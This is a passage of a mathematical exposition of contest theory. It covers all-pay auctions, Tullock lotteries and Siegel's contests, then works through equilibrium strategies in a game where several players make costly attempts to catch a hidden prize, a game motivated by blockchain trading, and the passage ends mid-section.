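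Hillman and Samet used this result to defend Posner's assumption that competition for a monopoly uses up the expected profit. Critics such as Franklin Fisher had objected that there may be few competitors, since lobbying often requires connections or inside knowledge that few firms have. In the all-pay auction, two equal competitors are enough to use up, on average, the whole value of the prize.

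### Minimum bids and risk aversion

Hillman and Samet also considered a minimum bid c, with no award if nobody bids. Each player then stays out with probability (c/v)^(1/(n−1)), and those who enter bid as they would without a minimum. If the minimum for the $10 prize is $1, each of two bidders stays out 10% of the time. Both stay out 1% of the time, so their average combined winnings are $9.90, which equals their average total spending. With five bidders, each stays out 56% of the time, and average total spending falls to $9.44. As the number of bidders grows, this total approaches v − c, or $9. The shortfall from v therefore never exceeds the minimum bid, just as it never exceeds the cost of one attempt in the hidden-opportunity game.

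The expected payoff is still zero in this version because staying out earns nothing. It would be positive if the seller gave the prize to a random player when nobody bid, because a player who stayed out would sometimes get the prize for free. With two players and a $1 minimum bid, each would stay out 20% of the time and expect to gain $1.

Risk-averse bidders spend less than v in total, however many of them there are. An equilibrium bid is still worth no more to them than staying out, but they must make money on average to make up for the risk.

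### Asymmetric equilibria among equal bidders

With two equal bidders, the all-pay auction has only one equilibrium, which is symmetric. With three or more, there are also asymmetric equilibria in which some bidders stay out and the rest bid as if they were alone in the auction. Hillman and Samet believed that all the asymmetric equilibria took this form, but Baye and colleagues found a continuum of others.

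In one of their examples, scaled to a $10 prize, Carol bids zero half the time and otherwise bids between $2.50 and $10. Ann and Bob bid anywhere from zero to $10. Below $2.50, each bids no more than x with probability x/5. Above that, all three use the distribution from the symmetric equilibrium. Between zero and $2.50, Ann and Bob bid higher than they would in the symmetric equilibrium, which keeps Carol out of that range. If she bid $1, she would beat both of them only 4% of the time, for an average winning of 40 cents. If Ann bids $1, she beats Bob with probability 0.2 and Carol with probability 0.5, so she wins 10% of the time and breaks even.

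Ann and Bob bid $3.54 each on average and Carol $2.92, for a total of $10. Carol could instead start at any other level between zero and $10, and each choice gives a different equilibrium. Baye and colleagues proved that in every equilibrium among equal bidders, each bidder's expected payoff is zero and the expected total of the bids is v.

In the war of attrition, by contrast, Ann can profit from an asymmetric equilibrium in which Bob sometimes quits at once. Suppose Bob similarly bid zero with probability 0.3 in a two-player all-pay auction. Ann could then win 30% of the time with a bid of almost nothing, so she would expect about $3. She would never bid more than $7, because a higher bid would earn her less than $3 even if it always won. But Bob could then bid just over $7, win for certain and keep nearly $3, so he would no longer be willing to bid zero. The war of attrition has no such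 ceiling, because Ann pays only for the time she uses. She can plan to stay for a very long time and still gain from Bob's early exits.

### Bidders with unequal valuations

Suppose the prize is worth $10 to Ann and $5 to Bob, and both know this. Bob never bids more than $5, so Ann can win for certain by bidding just over $5, and her expected payoff must be at least $5. It also can't be higher. She must sometimes bid close to $5, because if her bids always stayed below, say, $4, Bob could outbid her and make a profit. A bid of $5 earns Ann no more than $5, and by the indifference principle her other equilibrium bids earn the same.

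If the highest valuation, v₁, exceeds the second highest, v₂, the stronger bidder expects a payoff of v₁ − v₂ and the weaker expects zero. The stronger bidder bids uniformly between 0 and v₂. The weaker bids zero with probability (v₁ − v₂)/v₁ and otherwise bids uniformly over the same range. Bidders with valuations below v₂ stay out. Baye and colleagues credit this equilibrium to Hillman and Riley.

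In the example, Ann bids $2.50 on average and wins three times out of four. Bob stays out half the time and bids $1.25 on average. Their total spending of $3.75 is well below even Bob's valuation. Hillman and Riley's *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (1989) uses differences in valuation to explain why few groups take part in political contests and why they spend little compared with what is at stake.

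With the same two valuations in Levin's war of attrition, even the player who valued the prize more expected nothing. In the all-pay auction, the advantage is worth exactly the difference in valuations, so small differences have only small effects. If the prize is worth $10 to Ann and $9.99 to Bob, Ann expects one cent. The zero payoff is therefore a good approximation for bidders who are only roughly equal. (Bidders whose valuations are private can expect to keep more.)

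Ann would also keep $5 in an ordinary auction in which only the winner pays, since she would have to pay about $5 to outbid Bob. Levine, Mattozzi and Modica work out when two bidders with known values get the same payoffs from first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions. The seller's revenue can still differ. Here it is $5 in the ordinary auction and $3.75 in the all-pay auction. The $1.25 is lost because Bob, who values the prize at $5 less than Ann does, wins the all-pay auction a quarter of the time.

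With one strong bidder and several equally weak ones, there is again a continuum of equilibria, but revenue now differs between them. If a third player also values the prize at $5, expected total spending is $3.75 when only one weak player competes and $3.62 when both compete using the same strategy. In both cases Ann's expected payoff is $5 and each weak player's is zero.

Baye and colleagues apply this to a contest in which several firms lobby for a monopoly and a consumer group lobbies against it. A firm that wins gains the monopoly profit. If the group wins, consumers keep that amount and also avoid the deadweight loss, which is the value that monopoly pricing destroys. If the profit and the deadweight loss are each $5 million, the contest is the same as Ann's, with amounts in millions. When one firm lobbies, the two sides spend $3.75 million on average, and the firm wins a quarter of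 the time, for an expected deadweight loss of $1.25 million. If all the lobbying money is wasted, the total expected waste from lobbying and deadweight loss is $5 million, equal to the monopoly profit. Baye and colleagues show that this equality holds in every equilibrium of the contest.

### Reach, threshold and power

Contestants may also differ in how easily they can compete. For example, one firm may have an early lead while another is better at catching up. *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel 2009) gives a formula for payoffs in such cases. Each player chooses a score, and the m players with the highest scores each win one of m identical prizes. The cost of a score may differ between players and may also depend on whether the player wins.

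A player's reach is the highest score the player could choose without making a loss if certain to win. With m prizes, the threshold is the (m + 1)th-highest reach, so with one prize it is the second-highest. A player's power is the payoff from winning for certain with a score equal to the threshold.

Suppose three lobbyists compete for a $10 licence, and their scores measure influence over the official who awards it. Ann pays 80 cents a point and Bob pays $1. Carol is well connected, so her first five points cost only 20 cents each, but every further point costs her $3. Bob's reach of 10 points is the second highest, so it is the threshold.

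| Lobbyist | Reach | Cost of 10 points | Power | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 12.5 points | $8 | $2 | $2 |
| Bob | 10 points | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Carol | 8 points | $16 | −$6 | $0 |

Siegel proved that each player's expected payoff equals the player's power, or zero if the power is negative. Ann can guarantee herself almost $2 by scoring just over 10, which neither rival can afford to beat. Now consider any two players and the lowest score that either uses. Whoever uses it almost certainly loses to the other, so can't expect a profit. At least one player in every pair therefore expects zero, and since Ann expects a profit, Bob and Carol must both expect zero. Ann can't expect more than $2 because she must sometimes score 10 or close to it, since otherwise Bob could beat both rivals for less than $10.

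Someone always wins the licence and Ann gains $2 on average, so the three lobbyists spend an average total of $8. Carol sometimes bids although she expects to gain nothing. If she always stayed out, Ann and Bob would play the two-player equilibrium, and Carol could then buy five points for $1 and win 30% of the time, for an average profit of $2. If her connections instead gave her 12.5 points for free, neither rival could profitably beat her, and she would win without anyone spending anything.

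These payoffs do not depend on what losing players pay. If bidders paid half their bid in advance and the other half only if they won, they would bid differently, but each would expect the same payoff.

If all the players are identical, each has a power of zero. Siegel's main theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires that only the player who sets the threshold have a power of zero. But identical players must have equal payoffs in any equilibrium, because each could score just above the highest score another uses, at almost the same cost and with at least as good a chance of winning. The argument about the lowest score still shows that at least one player has an expected payoff of zero, so they all do. This also holds with several prizes, as long as there are more players than prizes.

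A tie for the highest reach does not guarantee that every player's expected payoff is zero. Siegel constructed a contest in which two players tie for the highest reach and a third has costs that start low and later rise very steeply. In one equilibrium, the third player almost always wins and keeps nearly the whole prize, even though its power is far below zero. Slightly changing either of the other two players' valuations makes the theorem apply again and eliminates this equilibrium.

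The theorem also assumes that each player chooses a single score. Mazorra and colleagues point out that players in the hidden-opportunity game choose both when to act and how many times. The zero payoff in that game therefore needs a separate proof.

### The Tullock lottery

Equal players can keep part of the prize if the highest bidder doesn't always win. In 1980, Tullock proposed a contest in which Ann, bidding x against Bob's y, wins with probability

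x^R / (x^R + y^R).

Ann and Bob both still pay their bids. When R is 1, the contest is a lottery in which every dollar buys one ticket. For a $10 prize, each spends $2.50 in equilibrium and expects a profit of $2.50.

The lottery differs from the all-pay auction in how much each extra cent adds to the chance of winning. If Bob spends $2.50 in the lottery, Ann's first cent raises her chance by about 0.4 percentage points, which is worth 4 cents. Each further cent adds less, and once she has spent $2.50, another cent is worth only what it costs, so she stops. She makes an expected profit because the earlier cents were worth more than they cost. In the equilibrium of the all-pay auction with two equal bidders, every cent from zero to $10 adds 0.1 percentage points, which is worth one cent, so neither bidder expects a profit.

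The number of players also matters in the lottery. With n equal players, each spends v(n − 1)/n² and has an expected payoff of v/n². Five players competing for $10 spend $8 in total and have an expected payoff of 40 cents each. As more players join, total spending approaches the value of the prize.

A higher R makes the chance of winning more sensitive to differences between the bids. With two players and R no greater than 2, each bids Rv/4 and has an expected payoff of (v/2)(1 − R/2). For a $10 prize, each bids $3.75 and expects a payoff of $1.25 when R is 1.5. When R is 2, each bids $5 and expects a payoff of zero.

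For R = 3, the same formula gives bids of $7.50 each, or $15 in total for a $10 prize. These bids aren't an equilibrium, since either player could avoid the expected loss by bidding nothing, but some economists took them as a sign that contests could waste more than the prize was worth. Baye and colleagues showed in 1994 that when R is above 2, the players randomise in a symmetric equilibrium. Their total spending averages no more than the prize's value, and exactly that value if they can bid any amount. The all-pay auction is the limiting case in which R is infinite.

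The zero payoff therefore doesn't require the highest bidder to be certain of winning. When R is 2, a player who bids $6 against $5 still loses 41% of the time. The zero payoff depends on whether a slightly higher bid improves a player's chances enough to be worth its cost. In a talk at the Tinbergen Institute, Christian Ewerhart defined a class of "elastic" contests, in which a player who faces a given bid wants either to beat it or to stay out. In every equilibrium of such a contest, at most one player has a nonzero expected payoff. The simple lottery isn't elastic, since the best reply to a bid of $2.50 is another bid of $2.50.

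*Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction* (Ewerhart, 2017) also gives conditions under which every equilibrium of a contest with a little randomness has the same payoffs and revenue as the all-pay auction. In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the bids instead of their ratio. At most one player bids more than zero when there is a lot of randomness, but when there is very little, at least two players bid up to the second-highest valuation, as in the all-pay auction.

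Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) ask in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* whether players who fight a series of battles spend as much in total as the prize is worth, when each battle follows a rule like Tullock's with R no greater than 1. They prove that total spending always stays below the value of the prize if some finite series of wins can decide the contest. In a tug-of-war, where a player must get a set number of wins ahead, spending doesn't approach the full value even if the required lead is very large, because a player who falls far behind nearly gives up. Spending does approach the full value if the prize goes to the first player to win a large number of battles in a row, because a single loss sends the leader back to the start, which gives the player who is behind a reason to keep fighting.

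## One attempt each at a hidden opportunity

In the hidden-opportunity game of Mazorra and colleagues, every attempt costs the same and waiting is free, so players choose only when to act and how often. Unlike bidders in an all-pay auction, they can't improve their chance of winning by paying more for an attempt. In the simplest case, attempts are so expensive that nobody makes more than one.

### The rules

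A prize worth 1 appears at a random time T between 0 and 1. Each attempt costs c, a fraction of the prize. The first player to act after T wins the prize, and ties are broken at random. An attempt before T fails but still costs c. If nobody acts after T, nobody gets the prize.

Players find out when the prize appeared only after the period ends, and they can't see each other's attempts. Nothing they learn during the period can change their plans, so they may as well choose all their times at the start.

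Mazorra and colleagues had blockchain traders in mind. When a large trade moves the price on an exchange, whoever trades next can often make a profit. On some blockchains, the operator handles trades in order of arrival, and nobody can see pending trades until the operator publishes the next batch. A trader who waits to see the large trade may be too late. Traders therefore send orders in advance that go through only if they would make a profit, and they pay a fee whether or not the orders go through. Each period of the game runs from one publication to the next. If nobody's order arrives after the large trade, Mazorra and colleagues assume that someone else captures the profit, for example through an auction for first place in the next batch.

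The prize can vary in value. Players care only about averages, so they treat it as if it were always worth its average. If that average is below the cost of an attempt, nobody acts.

In *Opportunity Hunters*, Eilat, Neeman and Solan (2023) study a similar game in which two players pay each time they check for a hidden prize. But their game has no deadline, and each player sees the other's checks, so both learn from a failed check that the prize has yet to appear.

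### Why the arrival time can be uniform

From here on, T is uniform, so the probability that the prize appears in any time interval equals the interval's length. Mazorra and colleagues show that this assumption loses no generality, because a different arrival pattern only changes how the players should measure time.

Suppose the probability that the prize has appeared by time t is t², so it tends to appear late. If the players use a special clock that shows t² when the true time is t, the prize is equally likely to appear at any moment on that clock. The clock runs slowly at first and faster later, but it never changes the order of events, so the same player wins and everyone pays for the same number of attempts. An equilibrium on one clock is therefore an equilibrium on the other. If players should not act until the special clock shows 0.5, they should not act until the true time is about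 0.71.

This works only if the special clock never jumps or stops. It would jump if the prize had a positive probability of appearing at a single instant, and it would stop during any period in which the prize could not appear. The method would fail in a war of attrition, because players' costs there depend on how long they wait, so changing the clock would change those costs.

### Why fixed times fail

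Two players can't both plan to act at the same instant, since either would gain by moving slightly earlier. Different fixed times don't work either, because whoever acts first can always gain by waiting a little longer. If Ann plans to act at 0.6 and Bob at 0.9, Ann can wait until 0.89 and raise her chance of winning from 60% to 89% at no extra cost.

This leaves the possibility that only Ann acts. She would then wait until time 1, when she is certain to win. But if an attempt costs half the prize, Bob could act at time 0.75 and win with probability 0.75, for an expected profit of a quarter of the prize. And if nobody planned to act, anyone could take the prize by acting at time 1. The proof by Mazorra and colleagues extends this reasoning to players who make several attempts.

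### The chance that an attempt wins

Suppose Ann acts at time x, and her rivals' last attempt was at time 0.6. She wins if the prize has appeared since then, which has probability x − 0.6. If no rival has acted yet, she wins if the prize has appeared at all, which has probability x. Ann's overall chance of winning is therefore the expected time since her rivals' last attempt, counting from time 0 if they haven't made one.

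The void probability leads to the same result. If the prize appeared at time t, Ann wins with probability V(t,x), the probability that no rival acts between t and x. Since T is uniform, her chance of winning is

∫₀ˣ V(t,x) dt.

Suppose that players sometimes stay out in equilibrium. Staying out earns nothing, so by the indifference principle every attempt in the support must also earn nothing on average. It costs c and wins a prize of 1, so it must win with probability c:

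∫₀ˣ V(t,x) dt = c for every x in the support.

Ann's rivals must therefore act just often enough to keep the expected time since their last attempt equal to c.

The support runs from c to 1. An attempt before time c wins with probability less than c, because the probability that the prize has appeared by then is less than c. If the earliest attempts came later than c, a player could profit by acting just before them. The support also has no gaps. If nobody acted between 0.7 and 0.8, a player who planned to act at 0.7 could wait until 0.8 and raise the chance of winning by 0.1, with no added risk that a rival wins first. The support extends to time 1 for the same reason.

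### The solution for two players

Let F(x) be the probability that Bob has acted by time x. If he acts at most once, V(t,x) is 1 − F(x) + F(t), and the condition becomes

∫₀ˣ [1 − F(x) + F(t)] dt = c.

To find F, consider what happens if Ann waits from x to x + dx, where dx is very short. She gains the chance dx that the prize appears during the wait. But Bob may act during the wait, with probability F′(x) dx. If he does, this is his only attempt, so without it she would have won any prize that had appeared since time 0. Bob's attempt therefore costs her a chance of x. The gain and the loss balance if

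xF′(x) = 1.

The density of Bob's attempts is therefore 1/x. It falls over time because Ann has more to lose later on, so a smaller risk is enough to offset the gain from waiting. Since F(c) = 0, adding up the density from c to x gives

F(x) = log(x/c) for x between c and 1,

where log is the natural logarithm.

Substituting this into the condition confirms that it works. F(t) is zero before time c, so the integral equals

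x − x log(x/c) + ∫_c^x log(t/c) dt.

The last term is x log(x/c) − x + c. Everything cancels except c, as required.

Each player acts with total probability F(1) = log(1/c). This can't exceed 1, so the solution holds only if c is at least 1/e, or about 0.368. When c is above 1/e, each player stays out with positive probability, as the derivation assumed. Mazorra and colleagues prove that the game has no other symmetric equilibrium.

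The rules allow more attempts, but at these costs a second one isn't worth making. Suppose c is 0.4, so Bob stays out 8.4% of the time, and Ann acts at both 0.4 and 1. Either attempt would win 40% of the time on its own. But if the prize appears before 0.4 and Bob never acts, her first attempt takes the prize that her second would have won. This happens 3.3% of the time, so the second attempt adds only 36.7 percentage points to her chance of winning, which is too little to cover its cost of 0.4. More generally, the chance of winning with two attempts is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so together they can't make a profit when each only breaks even.

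At c = 1/e, Bob always acts, and a player who makes a first attempt at time c would break even on a second at time 1. When c is lower, players make several attempts.

### An attempt that costs half the prize

If c is 1/2, nobody acts in the first half of the period. Each player then acts with probability log 2, or 0.693, and stays out with probability 0.307.

Ann has a 0.5 chance of winning whenever she acts. If she acts at time 0.5, Bob can't have acted before her, so she wins if the prize has appeared by then, which has probability 0.5. If she acts at time 1, she is certain to win if Bob has stayed out, which has probability 0.307. If Bob has acted, she wins only if the prize appeared after he did. He acts at time 0.72 on average, so the average probability of this is 0.28. Her overall chance is 0.307 + 0.693 × 0.28, which is again 0.5.

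The two players make 1.386 attempts on average, at a total expected cost of 0.693. If their expected payoffs are zero, the chance that somebody wins must also be 0.693. We can check this directly, because somebody wins exactly when the prize appears before the latest attempt. For example, if the latest attempt is at 0.8, the chance is 80%.

| Who acts | Probability | Average time of latest attempt | Contribution to the chance that somebody wins |
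|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | 48.0% | 0.804 | 0.386 |
| One player | 42.5% | 0.721 | 0.307 |
| Neither player | 9.4% | none | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.693.

A player with no rivals would make one attempt at time 1, win for certain and keep 0.5. Competition uses up this profit in two ways. The players miss the prize 30.7% of the time, which costs them 0.307 on average. They also make more than one attempt between them on average, and the extra attempts cost 0.193.

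The total cost depends on the price of an attempt.

| Attempt cost c | Chance that each player acts | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 36% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 92% | 0.73 |
| 0.368 | 100% | 0.74 |

Over this range, players spend more in total as the cost of an attempt falls. In the two-player war of attrition, by contrast, the waiting cost k does not affect total spending, because somebody always wins the prize. Here, often nobody wins when attempts are expensive, which lowers the expected value of the prize won and therefore the total costs that match it.

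### The equation for n players

With n players, Ann has n − 1 independent rivals, and all of them must leave the interval from t to x empty. The condition for the first attempt is therefore

∫₀ˣ [1 − F(x) + F(t)]^(n−1) dt = c.

Mazorra and colleagues differentiate this to get

F′(x) = 1 / ((n − 1) I(x)), where I(x) = ∫₀ˣ [1 − F(x) + F(t)]^(n−2) dt.

This balances the same gain and loss as before. If Ann waits for dx, she gains a chance dx of a new prize. One of her n − 1 rivals acts during the wait with probability (n − 1)F′(x) dx. Without that attempt, she would have won any prize that had appeared since the last attempt by the other n − 2 rivals. The expected length of that time is I(x), so she loses a chance I(x) of winning. With two players there are no other rivals, and I(x) is x.

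With more players, the rate at which I changes depends on a similar integral with a lower power, and so on down to x itself. This gives a chain of n − 1 differential equations, which a computer can solve step by step from x = c. Mazorra and colleagues prove that the solution is unique.

### A solution for three players

The case of three players has a solution that can be worked out by hand from their equation. I(x) is now the expected time since the last attempt by one particular rival. The equations are

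F′ = 1/(2I) and I′ = 1 − xF′ = 1 − x/(2I),

with F = 0 and I = c at time c.

It helps to work with the ratio u = I/x, which equals 1 at time c. Replacing I with ux turns the equations into

F′ = 1/(2ux) and xu′ = −(2u² − 2u + 1)/(2u).

Dividing F′ by u′ removes x:

dF/du = −1/(2u² − 2u + 1).

The solution with F = 0 at u = 1 is F = π/4 − arctan(2u − 1), with angles in radians. Rearranging gives u = 1/(1 + tan F). The equation for F′ also says that log x rises by 2u for each unit of F, so integrating 2/(1 + tan F) from 0 gives

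x = c e^F (sin F + cos F).

This formula gives the time x by which a player has acted with probability F. For example, if c is 0.3, a player has acted with probability 0.5 by time 0.67. F has no equally simple formula in terms of x, but x always rises as F goes from 0 to 1, so each time corresponds to only one probability.

All three players act for certain if F reaches 1 exactly at time 1. This happens when

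c = 1 / (e(sin 1 + cos 1)) ≈ 0.266.

Each player sometimes stays out at higher costs and makes repeated attempts at lower ones. So if an attempt costs 0.3, two players would make repeated attempts, but three would each make at most one.

When c is 1/2, each of three players acts with probability 0.416. Together they make 1.25 attempts and spend 0.62 on average. Two players make 1.39 attempts and spend 0.69, so adding a third player lowers total spending.

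An attempt at time 1 wins if no rival has acted since the prize appeared, and this must happen half the time. With two players, the one rival must therefore miss the prize half the time, but both players miss it only 31% of the time. With very many players, leaving one out makes almost no difference, so the whole group misses the prize almost half the time. Together, the players then win only about 0.5 on average and spend the same amount. Mazorra and colleagues prove that the expected number of attempts approaches 1/c − 1 as the number of players grows, which is one attempt when c is 1/2.

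The attempts also become more evenly spread over time. With many players who each rarely act, one rival's attempt is almost no evidence of what the others have done. If a rival makes an attempt just before Ann does, she loses her whole chance of winning, which is c. To balance the gain from waiting, her rivals together must act at a constant rate of 1/c from time c onwards. At c = 1/2, that is a rate of two attempts per period, during the second half only.

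### When each player has one free attempt

*A game of timing and visibility* (Lotker, Patt-Shamir and Tuttle, 2008) studies a closely related game in which players keep a positive payoff. Each player must act exactly once, and acting is free. A player's payoff is the time until the next rival acts, or until the end of the period if none does.

*Timing Games and Shared Memory* (2005), by the same researchers, describes the players as advertisers who share a single space, such as a spot on a web page. Readers arrive at a constant rate, and each new advertisement replaces the one before it. Each advertiser wants to stay visible as long as possible. *Publish and perish* (2006) describes the same situation with products that compete to be the latest release.

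Acting early leaves more time before the end, but it gives more rivals the chance to replace the advertisement. For two players, Lotker and colleagues found that the equilibrium density is 1/(1 − x) for times x between 0 and 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, and that nobody acts later. Each player's expected payoff is 1/e, which means each advertisement is visible for about 37% of the period on average.

This is the hidden-opportunity game with time running backwards. In the hidden-opportunity game, an attempt covers the time back to the previous rival attempt or to the start. An advertisement covers the time forward to the next rival advertisement or to the end. If we replace x with 1 − x, the advertisers' density becomes 1/x between 1/e and 1, and the probability of having acted by time x becomes

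log(x) + 1 = log(x/(1/e)).

This is the two-player solution log(x/c) with c = 1/e. At that cost, players in both games always act, and they choose their times from the same distribution, except that time is reversed. Each player wins 1/e on average. The advertisers keep this amount, but players in the hidden-opportunity game spend 1/e on their attempts, so their expected payoff is zero.

When the cost c of an attempt exceeds 1/e, players stay out often enough for an attempt to win with probability c. The advertisers can't stay out, so their total probability of acting has to be 1, and the chance of winning adjusts instead. If w is that chance in the reversed game, the distribution function at time x is log(x/w), which reaches 1 at time 1 only if w is 1/e.

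*The Ordered Timeline Game* (Altman and Shimkin, 2015) links the two cases. It extends the advertising game to lists with several positions, such as classified advertisements with the newest at the top, and to an uncertain number of players. It also lets the number of readers vary over time and shows that a change of clock accounts for this variation, as it does for the arrival time of the hidden prize. In one version, each of two players takes part with probability q. When only the top position has value, a participant's expected payoff is e^(−q).

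If taking part were voluntary and cost c, players would want to join as long as e^(−q) was above c. They would be indifferent when e^(−q) = c, or q = log(1/c), which is also the probability of acting in the hidden-opportunity game. At c = 1/2, a player with no rival would win 1, but a rival who takes part 69.3% of the time reduces the expected winnings to 0.5, so the expected profit is zero. At c = 0.2, players still profit even if both always take part, because each wins 0.368 on average.

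### More players with one free attempt

Lotker and colleagues proved that in a symmetric equilibrium with n players, each player's expected payoff lies between 1/(n + 1) and 1/n. The upper bound holds because the players share a period of length 1, and the space is empty until the first of them acts.

The lower bound follows from the case where an advertiser acts at time 0, which is in the support. The advertisement stays up until the first of the n − 1 rivals acts, which takes w on average. The first of all n players acts sooner on average, since one more player might be first. Until then the space is empty, and this lasts 1 − nw on average, because the players share the rest of the time. So w > 1 − nw, which gives w > 1/(n + 1).

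With ten players, each therefore keeps between 9.1% and 10% of the period. Competition reduces each player's share but wastes less than 10% of the total.

Lotker and colleagues had no exact formula for the payoff with more than two players, so they divided the period into equally spaced times and designed an algorithm that finds the equilibrium of this simpler game. The algorithm guesses the payoff, works out the probability of each time in turn, and adjusts the guess until the probabilities fit. Lotker and colleagues chose this method partly to avoid solving a system of differential equations.

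The three-player solution above also gives the exact three-player payoff when attempts are free. Reversing time again shows that this payoff must equal the cost at which all three players act for certain in the hidden-opportunity game, which is 1/(e(sin 1 + cos 1)), or about 0.266. This lies between the bounds of 1/4 and 1/3.

Altman and Shimkin derived a differential equation for any number of players and solved it numerically for examples with up to 51. The distribution of posting times came close to uniform as the number of players grew. They also found that it is exactly uniform when the number of participants follows a Poisson distribution, which describes a large population whose members each take part independently and rarely. A uniform distribution matches the constant rate of attempts in the hidden-opportunity game with many players.

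### The limit of one attempt

Players can expect a positive payoff even when attempts have a cost. Suppose two players in the hidden-opportunity game can make only one attempt each, at a cost of 0.2. Both always act, using the distribution for c = 1/e. Each wins 0.368 on average and keeps 0.168 after paying for the attempt. In general, when two players have one attempt each, each player's expected payoff is 1/e − c if c is below 1/e, and zero if c is higher.

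| Attempt cost c | Each player's expected winnings | Each player's expected cost | Each player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 0.2 | 0.368 | 0.2 | 0.168 |
| 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0 |

In the last row, each player sometimes stays out, so the expected cost is below the price of an attempt.

The profit at c = 0.2 depends on the limit of one attempt each. If Ann alone were allowed a second attempt, she could act at both 0.368 and 1. Bob always acts between those times, so her first attempt would win any prize that had appeared by 0.368, and her second would win only a prize that appeared after his attempt. Each of her attempts would win with probability 0.368. Ann would spend 0.4 and win 0.736 on average, doubling her expected profit from 0.168 to 0.336. Bob would have the same reason to add an attempt, so one attempt each is not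 an equilibrium without the limit.

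## Why repeated attempts leave every player with zero

When the cost of an attempt is low and players may make as many as they like, one attempt each isn't an equilibrium. *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks* (2022) recounts a proof by Lotker and colleagues that two players who must each act exactly once have a single equilibrium, so there is only one candidate to check.

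It fails because Ann can double her expected profit by adding a second attempt, just as she could at c = 0.2. If an attempt costs a tenth of the prize, acting at both 0.368 and 1 raises her payoff from 0.268 to 0.536. A third attempt at 0.65 would add 12 percentage points to her chance of winning, which is worth more than the attempt costs. Bob has the same reasons to add attempts.

Mazorra and colleagues show that acting at a constant random rate can't be an equilibrium either. Under this strategy, called a Poisson process, a player is equally likely to act at every moment, however recent the last attempt was. Suppose Ann acts at 0.50 and again at 0.55. Any prize that appeared before 0.50 has already gone to her or Bob, so her second attempt can win only a prize that appears between 0.50 and 0.55. It wins at most 5% of the time and costs 10% of the prize, so she should cancel it. A Poisson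 process can produce attempts less than 0.1 apart whatever its rate. At ten attempts per period, the next attempt comes within 0.1 of the last one 63% of the time.

### Why the result needs a proof

Mazorra and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one symmetric equilibrium for two or more players and any attempt cost between 0 and 1. Each player's expected payoff in this equilibrium is zero.

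When attempts are expensive, the payoff must be zero because players sometimes stay out. This argument doesn't apply when attempts are cheap, because players who make repeated attempts in equilibrium always make at least one. In principle, they could all make a profit.

One way around the problem is to assume that expected payoffs are zero. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (2026), a model of spam on blockchains, lets any trading bot enter and defines equilibrium as the point where another bot could no longer make a profit. But free entry can't explain why two players would compete away the whole prize when no third player can enter. The proof by Mazorra and colleagues fixes the number of players, starts from any symmetric equilibrium, and derives the zero payoff from the players' best replies.

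### Where attempts can fall

A mixed strategy is now a probability distribution over whole schedules of attempts. At c = 0.1, no player would make more than ten attempts, since eleven would cost more than the prize is worth. The strategy still has no atoms, because a player who might tie can move that attempt slightly earlier without changing the rest of the schedule. The chance of winning therefore changes continuously with the times in the schedule, and every schedule in the support is a best reply.

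As before, no attempt comes before time c. Suppose the earliest attempt comes at a time a, later than c. If players sometimes stayed out, they could do better by acting between c and a, when no opponent has acted and the probability that the prize has appeared is above c. So every player must always act. Let b be the latest time at which a player ever makes a first attempt, and suppose Ann's schedule starts at b. She can add an attempt at a, which wins any prize that has appeared by then. This doesn't reduce what her other attempts win, because every opponent acts between a and b. The added attempt therefore earns her a − c. In the failed one-attempt candidate, a was 0.368 and b was 1, which gave Ann her extra 0.268. The earliest attempts must therefore come at exactly c.

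Attempts again leave no gaps between c and 1, because a player about to act at the start of a gap would wait until its end.

The objection to the Poisson process also gives a minimum distance between one player's attempts. An attempt at y that follows one at x adds only the chance of winning a prize that appears between them. This chance is less than y − x, since an opponent may get to the prize first. It must exceed the cost c to justify the second attempt, so the attempts must be more than c apart. At c = 0.1, a player can make at most nine attempts between 0.1 and 1.

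### How one attempt determines the next

Suppose Ann plans attempts at times s, x and y, and she delays the middle one by a short time dx. If the prize appears during the delay, the delayed attempt wins it. But Ann might have won that prize anyway with her attempt at y, if no opponent acted before then. The delay therefore gains her only (1 − V(x,y)) dx, where the void probability V(x,y) is the probability that no opponent acts between x and y.

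The delay also has a cost. An opponent may act during it and take a prize that appeared after s, which Ann would have won by acting on time. Write the probability of this as L(s,x) dx. In terms of V,

L(s,x) = −∫ₛˣ ∂V(t,x)/∂x dt.

Since x is part of a best reply, the gain and the loss must balance:

1 − V(x,y) = L(s,x).

For Ann's first attempt, s is 0. After her last attempt, there is no later one that might win the prize anyway, so the condition becomes L(s,x) = 1.

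The formula makes sense only if V has a derivative. Mazorra and colleagues prove that it does by considering an earlier attempt. If Ann acts ε earlier than x, she loses at most an ε chance of a prize that appears in that time. If opponents' attempts were bunched so tightly just before x that acting earlier gained her more than this, x would not be a best reply.

The condition also determines Ann's next attempt. Once she has acted at x, every prize that appeared before x has gone to somebody, so her later attempts can win only prizes that appear after x. Her best way to continue therefore depends on x, not on what she did before. For a given s and x, only one y satisfies the condition, because V(x,y) falls as y gets later. The exception is when the condition requires V(x,y) to be zero. Every y beyond a certain point then satisfies it, and players always use the earliest one.

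Each player randomises only the time of the first attempt, although players could randomise over whole schedules. A fixed rule, the successor map ψ, then determines the time of every later attempt. If Ann acts at x, she acts next at ψ(x), or not again if no further attempt is worth its cost.

### Later attempts have later successors

Suppose Ann is deciding whether to make her next attempt at 0.6 or at 0.7. Waiting gives an opponent more time to take any prize that has appeared since her last attempt. This risk applies to prizes that appeared between 0.3 and 0.6 if her last attempt was at 0.3, but only to those that appeared between 0.4 and 0.6 if it was at 0.4. The benefit of waiting is the same in both cases, because it comes from prizes that appear after 0.6. So if waiting until 0.7 is worthwhile after an attempt at 0.3, it is also worthwhile after one at 0.4.

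The difference between the two risks is

∫ [V(t,0.6) − V(t,0.7)] dt, from t = 0.3 to t = 0.4,

which can't be negative, because opponents are at least as likely to leave the shorter interval empty. Economists call this property increasing differences. It implies that a later attempt never has an earlier successor: if x₁ is before x₂, then ψ(x₁) is no later than ψ(x₂).

### An opponent always acts in between

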